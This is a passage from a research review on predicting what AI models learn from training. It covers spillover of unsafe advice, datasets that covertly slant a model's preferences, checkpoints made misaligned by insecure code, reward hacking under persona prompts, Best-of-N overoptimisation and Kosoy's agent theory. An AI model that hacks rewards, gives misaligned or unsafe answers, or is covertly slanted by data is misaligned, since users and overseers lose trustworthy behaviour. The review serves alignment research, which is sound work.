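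To test whether the line predicts new results, the team fitted it on four models and used it to predict the results of the fifth. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average result. The median was 0.94 for excessive flattery, the other trait in the study, and 0.67 for unsafe advice, and the typical error for both was about 10 percentage points. For unsafe advice, 7 of the 50 tests scored below zero. A notable exception was OLMo-3-7B, whose slope for medical questions was 0.16 when trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. For cooking questions, its R² was −6.81, partly because its rates varied so little that even moderate errors lowered the score sharply.

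The rates also depend on the grading instructions. Of more than half a million answers about medicine and home repairs, 25% counted as unsafe under the team's own instructions, while 4% counted as misaligned under those that Betley's team used for emergent misalignment. The points still lay near a line with either set of instructions, but the two sets give a developer very different estimates of how much unsafe advice to expect.

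A developer can make this forecast only after training, because it requires the model's rate in the training subject. Fitting the line also requires measurements of other models on the second subject. The forecast still bears on the fifth step of Kosoy's argument, that developers without a theory have weak grounds for extending the results of trials. In this case, they have fairly good grounds for extending a result from medicine to home repairs without any theory.

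### Reading a dataset before training on it

Training effects are hardest to predict when the data shows no visible sign of them, as in subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects in *From Data to Behavior*, using only the dataset and the model before it was trained on that data. They ran the model on each example, recorded its internal activity at the last token and averaged this over the dataset. They then multiplied the average by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activity while it answered test questions. The resulting change in its answers was their forecast.

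The team prepared datasets that push a model towards favouring a target animal, place or leader without mentioning it. People and language models had screened the examples, and neither a keyword search nor another language model found anything suspicious in them. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
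|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size, and the forecast for New York was wrong about the direction. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name the panda as the favourite, but 63.4% did after training.

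Even a rough warning could be useful when people see nothing wrong with a dataset, and this one takes about a fifth as much computing time as a training run. For Reagan, four examples were enough to show the direction. But each forecast is the best result over a range of strengths, and a developer who has not yet trained the model has no outcome to compare the forecasts with when choosing a strength. The datasets also consisted entirely of slanted examples. Wang and colleagues expect the task to be harder when such examples are mixed with ordinary ones, as they would be in practice.

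The results for safety were less clear. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions that never mention safety, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 44.9% of attacks, up from 40.8%, while the forecast was 52.1%. Fine-tuning on secure code made the model slightly less safe than fine-tuning on insecure code (47.9% against 45.4%), but the forecasts for the two were almost the same. A developer could therefore use the method to flag a dataset as a possible risk, but not to determine which of these two was worse.

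### The same data on a different starting model

All these forecasts take the starting model as given. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much depends on that model. The study used checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run.

Each checkpoint was tested on small problems that it could answer either by copying a pattern or by doing the task. In one test, the prompt shows three sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. After 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was right 81% of the time. After 2.19 trillion it was never right, and after 2.21 trillion it was right 82% of the time. Its loss and its scores on common benchmarks hardly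 changed over this period.

The same instability affected fine-tuning. When the team trained successive checkpoints on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer. The data, method and architecture were identical, and the results are averages over four random seeds. The claim that "training on insecure code causes broad misalignment" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model. Two checkpoints from the same pretraining run can respond differently to this training, even when the usual measurements show no sign of the difference.

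This complicates the finding that other models are the best guide to spillover. Hunter and colleagues used one version of each model, so their correlation of 0.71 does not show how well one checkpoint predicts another. However, the small tests did correctly forecast an effect of later training, though on very few checkpoints. Before post-training, Wen and colleagues used the tests to pick a checkpoint that generalised well and one that generalised badly, then gave both the same post-training. The first resisted 53% of attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the second resisted 21%.

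Wen and colleagues ruled out some ordinary explanations for the swings in behaviour between checkpoints. A single further training step barely changed a checkpoint's behaviour, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the parameters of several checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. They propose that general solutions compete with shallow ones for a network's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining determine which prevail. That would explain why larger models do better, but they offer it as a way of thinking about the problem and have not derived the swings from it.

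### Two informal theories of personas

The closest thing developers have to a theory of these effects is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah use to explain emergent misalignment in terms of the characters a model learned in pretraining. Hunter and colleagues describe post-training, on this view, as a kind of inference in which each example makes the characters that would have produced it more probable.

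Suppose a careful programmer is initially 1,000 times as probable as a saboteur, and the saboteur is twice as likely as the programmer to write each insecure example. Ten examples shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the two about equally probable. After 20 examples, the saboteur is about 1,000 times as probable. If the prompt asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the examples hardly change the odds. This fits the success of inoculation prompting.

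The theory is informal because it doesn't specify the characters, their initial probabilities or how likely each is to produce a given text, and nobody can supply these numbers for a real model. Developers can still use it to guess that training a model to show one trait should also give it the other traits of people who have that trait.

Some results suggest that the effects of training are partly predictable. Hunter and colleagues found that traits changed together in three groups, which were nearly the same in all three models. The first group contains narcissism, power-seeking, risk-seeking and claims of superintelligence. In the second, care for the user rises with agreeableness and falls as punitiveness and spite rise. The third contains honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. These groups resemble human personality, and correlations between traits in people predicted spillover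 in the models moderately well, at 0.32 for all pairs of traits and 0.41 for the pairs most strongly related in people.

Other results are harder for the theory to explain. If training selects a character, two methods that instil the same trait should have similar side effects, but the correlation between the side effects of supervised fine-tuning and those of reinforcement learning was only 0.42. A reward and a set of written examples may be different evidence about a character, but the theory doesn't specify how they differ. It also doesn't explain why the choice of layers matters. In Mukherjee's experiments, the unsafe examples provided the same evidence about the model's character whichever layers the team trained, yet the unsafe advice spread less when the team trained the last layers. Wen's checkpoints are easier to explain, because some may temporarily lack a link between insecure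 code and bad characters. But unless someone can measure that link before fine-tuning, the theory is compatible with either outcome and can't be used to predict which will occur.

In another test of informal theories, Hunter and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the effects of training, giving it a different theory in each of several conditions. One theory was that training favours the simplest feature that fits the data, and another was that models change the way people do. The forecasts' correlations with the actual effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and Claude did as well with no theory as with the best one.

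*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower question that developers often face, which is whether a behaviour trained under one system prompt will also appear under others. In the paper's example, OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when a prompt gave it a nerdy persona, then found it mentioning goblins in conversations where they did not belong. According to the persona hierarchy model, a language model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. In this model, training changes the default persona when the prompt brings out a similar one, so the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, training mostly changes that local persona.

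This can be tested before training. The team measured how far the internal activity under each of 15 prompts was from the activity without a system prompt. They then trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on each of four behaviours under each prompt, producing 120 trained models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. The further a prompt's activity was from the activity without a system prompt, the narrower the behaviour stayed, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger. Squaring these correlations suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness in the smaller model and a third in the larger.

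Zhao and colleagues also ran an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Using ordinary web text, they trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it does by default, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught it flattery under that prompt, narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. For mentions of goblins, narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. In one comparison, the first step left the distance almost unchanged, but narrowness for flattery still fell to 16.9 points. Distance from the default is therefore not the only cause, and earlier training of any kind may have some effect.

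The theory also led Zhao and colleagues to a remedy, a penalty in the training objective that holds a chosen persona in place. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, while the model kept its accuracy gains.

Of the two theories, the hierarchy model has the better forecasting record, because it specifies a quantity that developers can measure in advance. However, it covers less than the other theory. It gives some indication of where a behaviour will appear, but not of which other traits will come with it.

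### Regularities without an explanation

Mukherjee's line and Hunter's correlation between models are empirical regularities that describe what happened over a range of models and settings. With an explanation, developers would also know when to expect the pattern to fail. Mukherjee's line held when the learning rate, weight decay and amount of training changed, but not when different layers were trained. The team could not have predicted this from the line itself and had to find out by experiment.

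Mukherjee and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that certain layers contain the features that spread unsafe behaviour. They added a direction associated with unsafe answers to the activity of one layer at a time, without changing any parameters. This had the most effect in the middle of the network, and the slope did not fall steadily with depth, although it had in training. The location of features that produce unsafe answers when added directly therefore does not explain why training later layers limits the spread, and the researchers leave the cause open.

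Christiano's side can fairly answer that engineers often rely on regularities they can't explain. Developers plan expensive training runs around scaling laws, for example, although nobody can derive the exponents. A few more years of such work might give developers a collection of measured lines and distances that covers most ordinary uses. The forecasts in these studies are already some evidence against the weak reading of Kosoy's argument. But a developer who relied on the system prompt, the best forecast available before any training, would still put about three in ten pairs of effects in the wrong order.

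The forecasts also all concern how a model answers short prompts. None of these teams predicted what an agent would pursue over a long task, which is closer to a learned objective. Researchers also need measurements from the kind of situation each regularity is meant to cover. They can fit a line from medical advice to home repairs because they can ask any model about both, but they cannot extend it to situations where developers can no longer correct a model, because they have no measurements from those situations.

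## What would a theory have to supply for objectives to be specified reliably?

A theory could predict behaviour where developers have no measurements, but not every theory of training would help. Scaling laws, for example, accurately predict a model's loss but give no information about its aims.

The company that wants its assistant to pursue accuracy instead of approval would need four things from a theory:

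1. A precise statement of the objective. "Be accurate" leaves open whether the assistant may keep quiet about an unwelcome fact that nobody asked for. Until the company settles such cases, it cannot judge whether training succeeded.
2. A link from training choices to the learned objective. The company has to be able to work out from the data, the reward and the procedure which aim the assistant will learn, and what to change if it is the wrong one.
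3. A guarantee or error estimate for new situations. Since no such link will be exact, the company needs to know how often or how badly the assistant could fail on requests unlike its training data.
4. A measurement that confirms the result. A real training run may violate the theory's assumptions, so the company has to check the finished model, and good behaviour in tests is not enough.

So far theorists have made the most progress on guarantees, in simplified settings where only the reward can be wrong.

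### When a reward model is wrong about 1% of answers

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study Best-of-N, a simple way of optimising with a reward model. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. Each answer also has a true reward, unknown to the developer, which represents what the developer actually wants.

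Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1. The reward model scores 99% of the language model's answers correctly, and none of these scores is above 0.9. The other 1% of answers are worthless, but the reward model gives them a score of 1. A user who receives a single random answer gets a worthless one 1% of the time. Best-of-N, however, picks a worthless answer whenever there is at least one among the N, which has probability

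1 − 0.99^N

The chance of selecting a worthless answer is about 10% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and 99.3% for N = 500. The reward model is the same in each case and is 99% accurate on random answers. It fails almost always at N = 500 because the selection picks the answer with the highest score, and the highest scores are all mistakes. If the reward model had given the worthless answers a score of 0.2 instead, the selection would not have picked them, although the accuracy would still be 99%.

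Theorists measure such failures by regret. Here the regret of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π), where J is a policy's average true reward and π* is a good policy chosen for comparison. If π* always gives answers with a true reward of 0.9, Best-of-N at N = 500 has a regret of at least 0.89.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how low regret can be. It depends on two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error ε² on the answers that the language model normally writes, which is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 in the example. The other is the coverage coefficient C, which measures how far the comparison policy departs from the language model's habits. If the comparison policy gives only the best 1% of the language model's answers, it gives each of them 100 times as often as the language model does, and C is 100. The theorem applies when C is at least 16. For any method of choosing answers, there is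 some combination of a true reward and a reward model with this error for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the right-hand side is ¼ · √1 = 0.25, a quarter of the whole scale. If good answers make up only 1% of what the language model writes, a reward model with a mean squared error of 0.01 can be completely wrong about all of them, and no way of using its scores can correct for that.

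A theorem about specification can use the error on ordinary answers, which a developer can estimate by checking a sample, to describe what may happen under optimisation. It can also lead to a remedy. Huang and colleagues show that the regret of Best-of-N can grow with N, roughly as √(N · ε²). They designed an alternative that limits how strongly the selection can favour answers the language model rarely writes. The alternative's regret stays below a fixed bound however many answers it draws, and with the right setting that bound matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative's did not decline. However, the best setting depends on C and ε², and a developer may know neither.

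Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it also moves a model away from the data on which developers tested the reward. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a distance between reward functions that is meant to predict regret. Comparing the reward values directly doesn't work, because 0.001·R and −0.001·R are nearly equal everywhere yet rank all policies in opposite orders. The proposed measure removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to the same size, and then compares them. In environments with finitely many states and actions, a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret in the worst case. But a developer needs the true reward to calculate this distance for a learned one, so the guarantee depends on a precise statement of the objective.

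Other theorists work with only partial information about the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a bound on regret that requires only the angle between the true reward and the proxy, the reward that developers use in its place. Correlation between the two does not rule out reward hacking, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found even where the correlation was positive and significant. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) addresses this problem by training a policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that the policy cannot rely on the errors of any one proxy.

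These results all concern the gap between the alignment target and the training objective. They show what happens when an optimiser pursues a slightly wrong reward. But even a perfect reward does not determine which objective the model will learn, as CoinRun showed.

### From data to internal structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training choices affect the learned objective by shaping the network's internal structure. They observe that present alignment methods, from supervised fine-tuning to constitutional AI, work by changing the data that a model in effect trains on. The data shape the algorithms that develop inside the network, and those algorithms determine what it does with new inputs. Training scores alone do not reveal which algorithms have developed, so they conclude that aligning models by choosing data requires knowing both how data shape internal structure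 and how that structure determines generalisation.

Training has been compared with industrial chemistry. Chemical engineers control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction, much as AI developers control data and training settings, and scaling laws predict a model's loss much as reaction kinetics predict yield. But unlike AI developers, chemical engineers know the properties of their product in advance.

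Better data might not be enough to avoid the problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a specification so thorough, with a constitution and thousands of pages of detail, that only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model needs many effective parameters to represent them, while a crude rule that complies in most cases needs far fewer. According to singular learning theory, the crude rule can stay more probable for a long time even with this specification, although it fits the data less well. The more complicated the values, the more data it takes before the intended solution becomes more probable, even if every example is correct. In the earlier worked example, the simpler solution stayed more probable until about 670,000 examples. If the two complexities differed by 1,000 instead of 5, it would stay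 more probable until about 190 million.

The calculation assumes Bayesian learning, so it describes a mechanism that may occur in real training but doesn't predict that it will. It still shows that removing every error from the data would not by itself guarantee the result. Developers also often compress finished models to run them on phones or robots, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that this trades accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

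Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want mathematical foundations for interpretability, so that developers can read a network's structure, and for patterning, so that they can choose data to produce the structure they want. If the programme succeeded, developers would understand how training choices lead to the learned objective and could check the finished model. The data would still have to express the objective, because the programme includes no separate way of stating it. The researchers define alignment as an AI system trying to do what a human wants, and they leave aside whose wishes should count.

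One objection is that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has advanced with almost no theory of this kind. One reply is that practical engineers also built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, but safety came to require the theory. As the engines ran at higher pressures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate. This history supports the claim that theory matters under extreme conditions. It is weaker support for having the theory first, because engineers could study an exploded boiler and build a better one.

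The other objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand in the necessary detail. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that this is quite plausible, but reply that interpretability researchers have already found meaningful structure in large language models, which many people would once have doubted they could do. Finding some structure, however, is much easier than finding everything that affects a model's aims. Even among the tiny bracket networks, some followed the nested rule without the attention head that researchers had learned to look for.

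### An agent with a goal chosen in advance

Kosoy wants to understand agents well enough to design one around a chosen goal, instead of working out which goal a trained network has acquired. In her reply to Christiano, she wrote that people who understood how agents work could build one with a goal they know how to specify. She conceded in a footnote that they would still have to specify a goal that is good for humanity.

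*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an overview from 2023, describes a research programme that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove that a design is aligned if certain assumptions hold. The overview compares these proofs with those in cryptography. Proving a protocol secure doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, but it reduces the question of security to whether the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

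Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it does well only on average over all those environments. She objects that we live in just one universe, where such an agent might do badly.

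She therefore looks for regret bounds that hold in every environment of some class. Regret is the total reward an agent loses over T steps compared with the best policy for its environment. If an agent's regret is at most 10·√T, it loses at most 1,000 over 10,000 steps, an average of at most 0.1 per step. Over a million steps, the average loss is at most 0.01. Such an agent provably learns to act almost as well as if it had known its environment from the start.

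Such bounds are impossible in general because some mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are irreversible. Suppose that in one environment action A leads to a reward of −1 at every step forever and action B leads to +1, while in another environment the effects are swapped. Compared with an agent that chooses the better action, an agent that first chooses A with probability p loses on average 2p per step in the first environment and 2(1 − p) in the second. For any p, at least one of these losses is 1 or more, and it never shrinks because the agent cannot undo its first choice.

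This is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's worry that nobody may be able to try again after a serious failure. Ordinary regret bounds therefore fail in the situation that matters most for the strong reading of Kosoy's argument. One approach she suggests is to start from actions known to be safe and use them to discover others. She notes that an agent with a realistic range of hypotheses could do this only approximately.

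Standard theory also assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. A real agent is much smaller than the world and cannot hold an exact model of it, especially when the world contains other agents trying to model that agent. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this problem, as Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent picks the action with the best worst-case expected result over the set.

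For example, an agent may know only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails then has an expected value between −0.2 and 0.4. The agent judges the bet by the lowest of these values, so it declines and gets 0. Such a hypothesis can be true without being complete, because it leaves open whatever the agent does not know.

Some of this theory is already proved mathematics, including a consistent rule for updating these sets of distributions on new evidence and a regret analysis for a generalised bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Kosoy has since announced regret bounds for a broader framework of decision problems in which each decision has a set of possible probability distributions. In 2023 she listed extending the bandit results to full reinforcement learning as an open problem.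 She was also still looking for a range of hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for an agent to compute with.

### Learning the goal from a person

Kosoy's proposed answer to the problem of choosing a good goal is physicalist superimitation, a design that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls "currently informal". The AI would form hypotheses about which computations the universe is running, without treating its own viewpoint as special. It would look for agents among those computations and identify its user as the agent in closest causal contact with it at startup. It would then infer the user's goals and pursue them more capably than the user could. It would use the goals the user had before the AI began to influence the user, so it would gain nothing by making the user easier to satisfy.

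This requires the AI to infer goals from a policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann argued is impossible without further assumptions. Kosoy disagrees with them. She proposes a score for how well a utility function U, which gives a value to every possible course of events, explains a policy π:

score(U) = K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π by U) − K(U)

K of something is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A goal scores highly if it is short to describe but only long programs achieve it as well as π does. If a goal U takes 100 bits to describe and the shortest program that achieves it as well as π does takes 1,000 bits, the score is 900.

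This excludes the rival goals that concern Armstrong and Mindermann. If U is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including the simplest, so the score is not appreciably above zero. If π maximises R, it does as badly as possible by −R, and the simplest policy is again at least as good. The goal of doing exactly what π does takes about as long to describe as π itself, so its score is also near zero. But the formula excludes these goals by assuming that the agent pursues its goal competently, which is only partly true of humans.

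One reader of the overview pointed out a further difficulty. A short program could search through all possible plans for the one that best achieves U. This program would clearly be an agent, but its score would be close to zero because it would be hardly longer than U. Kosoy agreed and said that a realistic version of the measure would have to account for computing time as well as length.

Another reader questioned Kosoy's conjecture that an ideal agent's policy essentially determines its utility function. The reader argued that changing the utility of situations the agent never brings about would leave its best policy the same. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested repairs. So the utility function can again be underdetermined, even for an ideal agent whose whole policy is known, because the agent's behaviour need not reveal how it values situations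 it always avoids.

A proof that the design is aligned would also require the AI's beliefs to stay close to those the user would reach. Kosoy conjectures that two agents of the type she describes will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. She has stated this conjecture only informally, and it is unclear whether humans are agents of that type. She is fairly optimistic that the programme leads to a solution, but says most of the work lies ahead and may not be finished in time.

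Even a finished theory might not apply to today's language models. To use it, developers would have to build the new kind of agent or show that their trained networks behave like one. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already approximate the kind of learning she is trying to describe, but nobody has shown this. She gives the theory of deep learning a low priority, partly because many academics already study it and partly because a breakthrough there could also make AI more capable.

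### Can anyone state what people want?

The programme assumes that a person has something like a utility function. Many people doubt this, since humans choose inconsistently, change their minds and often seem to consist of parts that want different things. Kosoy replies that people who learn they have acted irrationally usually want to act differently, which suggests that the irrationality is an error in pursuing their values, not one of them. She also argues that calling an AI "aligned" assumes that people have roughly definite values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can use although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

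The comparison defends approximate models well in general, but it is a weaker defence of a powerful optimiser that relies on one. An astronomer's small error about the sun stays small, whereas in the Best-of-N example a small error in a reward model led to almost certain failure because selection favoured the outputs that the model overrated. If a utility function describes people well in ordinary life but badly in strange circumstances, an AI that maximises it may bring about those circumstances. Kosoy could add uncertainty about the user's values to the theory, and infra-Bayesian methods seem suited to that, but the user's actual values would have to be among the possibilities considered.

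A developer could also aim for something narrower than everything people value, and perhaps easier to state, such as corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct or stop it. Kosoy expects corrigibility to be hard to formalise because she does not find it a natural concept, though she thinks weak versions may be feasible.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' programme is less vulnerable to this objection because it does not need a formula for human values. But developers still cannot prove that a model has an objective they cannot state. Zhang and colleagues found contradictions in published specifications, which shows that companies have trouble stating even how a chatbot should behave.

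### Average performance and worst cases

The precision developers need depends on whether they want to predict average performance or guarantee a worst-case result. Learning mechanics mainly concerns averages, which are often what a developer wants to know. If an assistant answers ten million requests a day and flatters the user in one of every million, the company can expect about ten flattering answers a day and may decide to accept them. The same rate would be unacceptable if each failure were irreversible. The average is also a poor guide if the model or its users search for cases where it fails.

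Worst-case guarantees cover such cases, but they hold only under their assumptions and can be too pessimistic. Kosoy's example is an environment that gives a reward only after the agent types in a random password. A password of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities, and no agent can do better than guess. A bound that covers every environment this simple to describe must allow for that long search, even if the agent never encounters a password. Huang and colleagues also warn that their bounds may be conservative, since a real reward model's errors need not occur where they would do the most damage.

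The table shows what each line of research would give developers if it succeeded.

| Requirement | Science of data and structure | Kosoy's programme | Regret theorems for reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise statement of the objective | No, the data have to express it | Yes, if people have goals that it can identify | No, they take a true reward for granted |
| Link from training choices to the learned objective | Yes | Yes, but for a new kind of agent | No, they assume successful optimisation |
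| Guarantee or error estimate | An estimate, if structure predicts behaviour | A worst-case guarantee under stated assumptions | A worst-case bound on regret |
| Measurement that confirms the result | Yes, from the network's internal structure | Not by itself | Only of the reward model's error |

Kosoy's programme would meet the most demanding requirements, but it is the furthest from present systems. It would also depend on the kind of measurement that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to develop. A proof applies to a mathematical description of an agent, but engineers would run an approximation of that agent, probably with trained parts. To know that the proof still applied, they would have to check that the internal computations of those parts match the description.

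## Which tools already connect training data to what a model learns?

Researchers have several tools that connect training data to what a model learns, although none is a full theory. Patterning comes closest to what a developer needs, because it starts from the desired result and calculates which data should produce it. Wang and Murfet introduced it in January 2026 as the reverse of interpretability, which starts from a trained network and works out what it has learned. Other tools trace a behaviour back to training examples, flag examples that would push a model towards a named trait, or stop training from using a chosen part of the network's internal activity.

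### From the desired result to the data

Patterning relies on susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced for small language models. A susceptibility measures how much a quantity inside the network responds to a small change in the training data, just as magnetic susceptibility in physics measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. The quantity might be the local learning coefficient, or how much the loss rises when only one attention head's parameters vary. If giving one kind of text 1% more weight raises the quantity by 0.02, the susceptibility is 0.02 / 0.01, or 2.

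Researchers can estimate susceptibilities without retraining the network. They sample many parameter settings close to the trained one and record the internal quantity and the loss on a training example at each setting. If settings with a lower loss on the example also tend to have a higher value of the quantity, giving the example more weight should raise the quantity, because it makes those settings more probable. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the quantity and the example's loss, after subtracting the average loss from the example's loss. The same samples can be used for every example in the dataset.

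With several quantities and several kinds of data, the susceptibilities form a matrix χ, which has a row for each quantity and a column for each kind of data. If dh lists small changes in the data and dμ lists the resulting changes in the quantities, then

dμ = χ dh

A developer who wants a particular dμ inverts the equation:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that reaches the target, or comes as close to it as the data allow.

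Suppose there are two quantities and two kinds of text. The first kind affects only the first quantity, with a response of 2, and the second affects only the second quantity, with a response of 0.5. To raise both quantities by 1, the developer needs a data change of dh = (1/2, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2). If the second response were 0, no change in these data would move the second quantity, and the best the developer could do would be dh = (0.5, 0), which moves the quantities by (1, 0). A response of 0.01 would be almost as bad, because it would require a data change of 100, and the equation holds only for small changes.

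### Two experiments on small networks

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated text. After "the cat … the", heads in an early layer find the previous "the", and heads in a later layer copy the word that followed it. They used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. They took the tokens most strongly linked to this circuit in earlier measurements, changed the weight of those tokens in the loss, and trained four models at each setting.

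When the tokens had a weight of zero, the circuit barely formed. When they had double or quadruple weight, it formed sooner and became stronger. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with quadruple weight often had three. Removing the tokens also had the unintended effect of changing how the models responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

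The second experiment is more impressive because common sense gives little guidance about what to expect, whereas anyone might have guessed that a model trained without repetitions would not learn to continue them. It used the bracket task, in which both the equal-count rule and the nested rule fit all the training data. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks that had learned one rule, the other, or something in between, and looked for training strings that affected the complexity of the two solutions differently. They found two types. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, would be nested without the two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, also have two brackets too many of one kind, but for most of their length more brackets have been closed than opened.

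Both rules reject all these strings, so adding more of them gives a network no direct evidence about which rule to follow. The team still expected "almost nested" strings to favour the equal-count rule, because they would make the nested solution more complex. They expected "almost equal" strings to favour the nested rule. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings that only one of the rules accepts.

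| Training data | Average share of disputed strings answered by the nested rule |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned the equal-count rule. The extra "almost equal" strings worked less well. They were meant to make the equal-count solution more complex, but they made both solutions simpler, especially the nested one. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes.

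This result matters for the strong reading of Kosoy's argument. Developers cannot safely add examples that separate two aims if the aims differ only when a powerful model is beyond correction. The bracket experiment shows that developers can sometimes influence which rule a network learns using only examples on which the rules agree. However, to calculate which examples to use, Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule.

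### Patterning a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) reports the first practical test of the method, on a 9-billion-parameter reward model built from Google's Gemma 2. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. In open preference datasets, people choose the longer answer only 56–63% of the time, but reward models favor length more strongly than people do.

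The team measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is correct in the easy part of the test and incorrect in the hard part. The internal quantities were the model's losses on these two parts, averaged over nearby parameter settings, and the team aimed to raise the easy loss and lower the hard one. The formula gave a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, and the team retrained the model with those weights. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

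| Test | Ordinary training | After patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct answer longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: incorrect answer longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The accuracy gap between easy and hard questions shrank from 45 points to 17, with little change in overall accuracy. This is about as good as the best published alternative, which suppresses features linked to formatting when the model runs. Setting the weights by length alone did far worse, overshooting the target and losing more accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on hard questions rose by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for programming.

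A serious side effect was that accuracy on safety questions that a model ought to answer also fell, from 96.3% to 52.2% in the easy part. The researchers suspected training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal, since a general bias against long answers would suppress what the model learns from these pairs. They confirmed by experiment that this small class of pairs largely explained the fall. A target with separate quantities for each subject then raised accuracy by 10.2 points in the hard part and 1.7 points overall, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

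Patterning still involved trial and error, because the team chose the target and the strength of the change by trying several and comparing benchmark results. At the strength they chose, about 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers. But the same weights also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a Llama model with 8 billion, without being recalculated. A developer could therefore do the compute-heavy measurement on one model and reuse the result on a larger one.

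These experiments are still far from the objectives of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A reward model only scores answers, while an assistant or agent acts, and in reinforcement learning its actions change the data it learns from. A developer also has to choose the quantity μ. The company that wants accuracy instead of approval could use the loss on a benchmark of bad business plans, but that would directly target only behaviour it can already test. To cover other situations, it would need a quantity inside the model that tracks the aim itself. Researchers had such a quantity for the induction circuit and the two bracket rules because they already understood the circuit and the rules. Nobody has one for an aim in a frontier model, and Wang and Murfet say the link between their quantities and safe behaviour needs further study.

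### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

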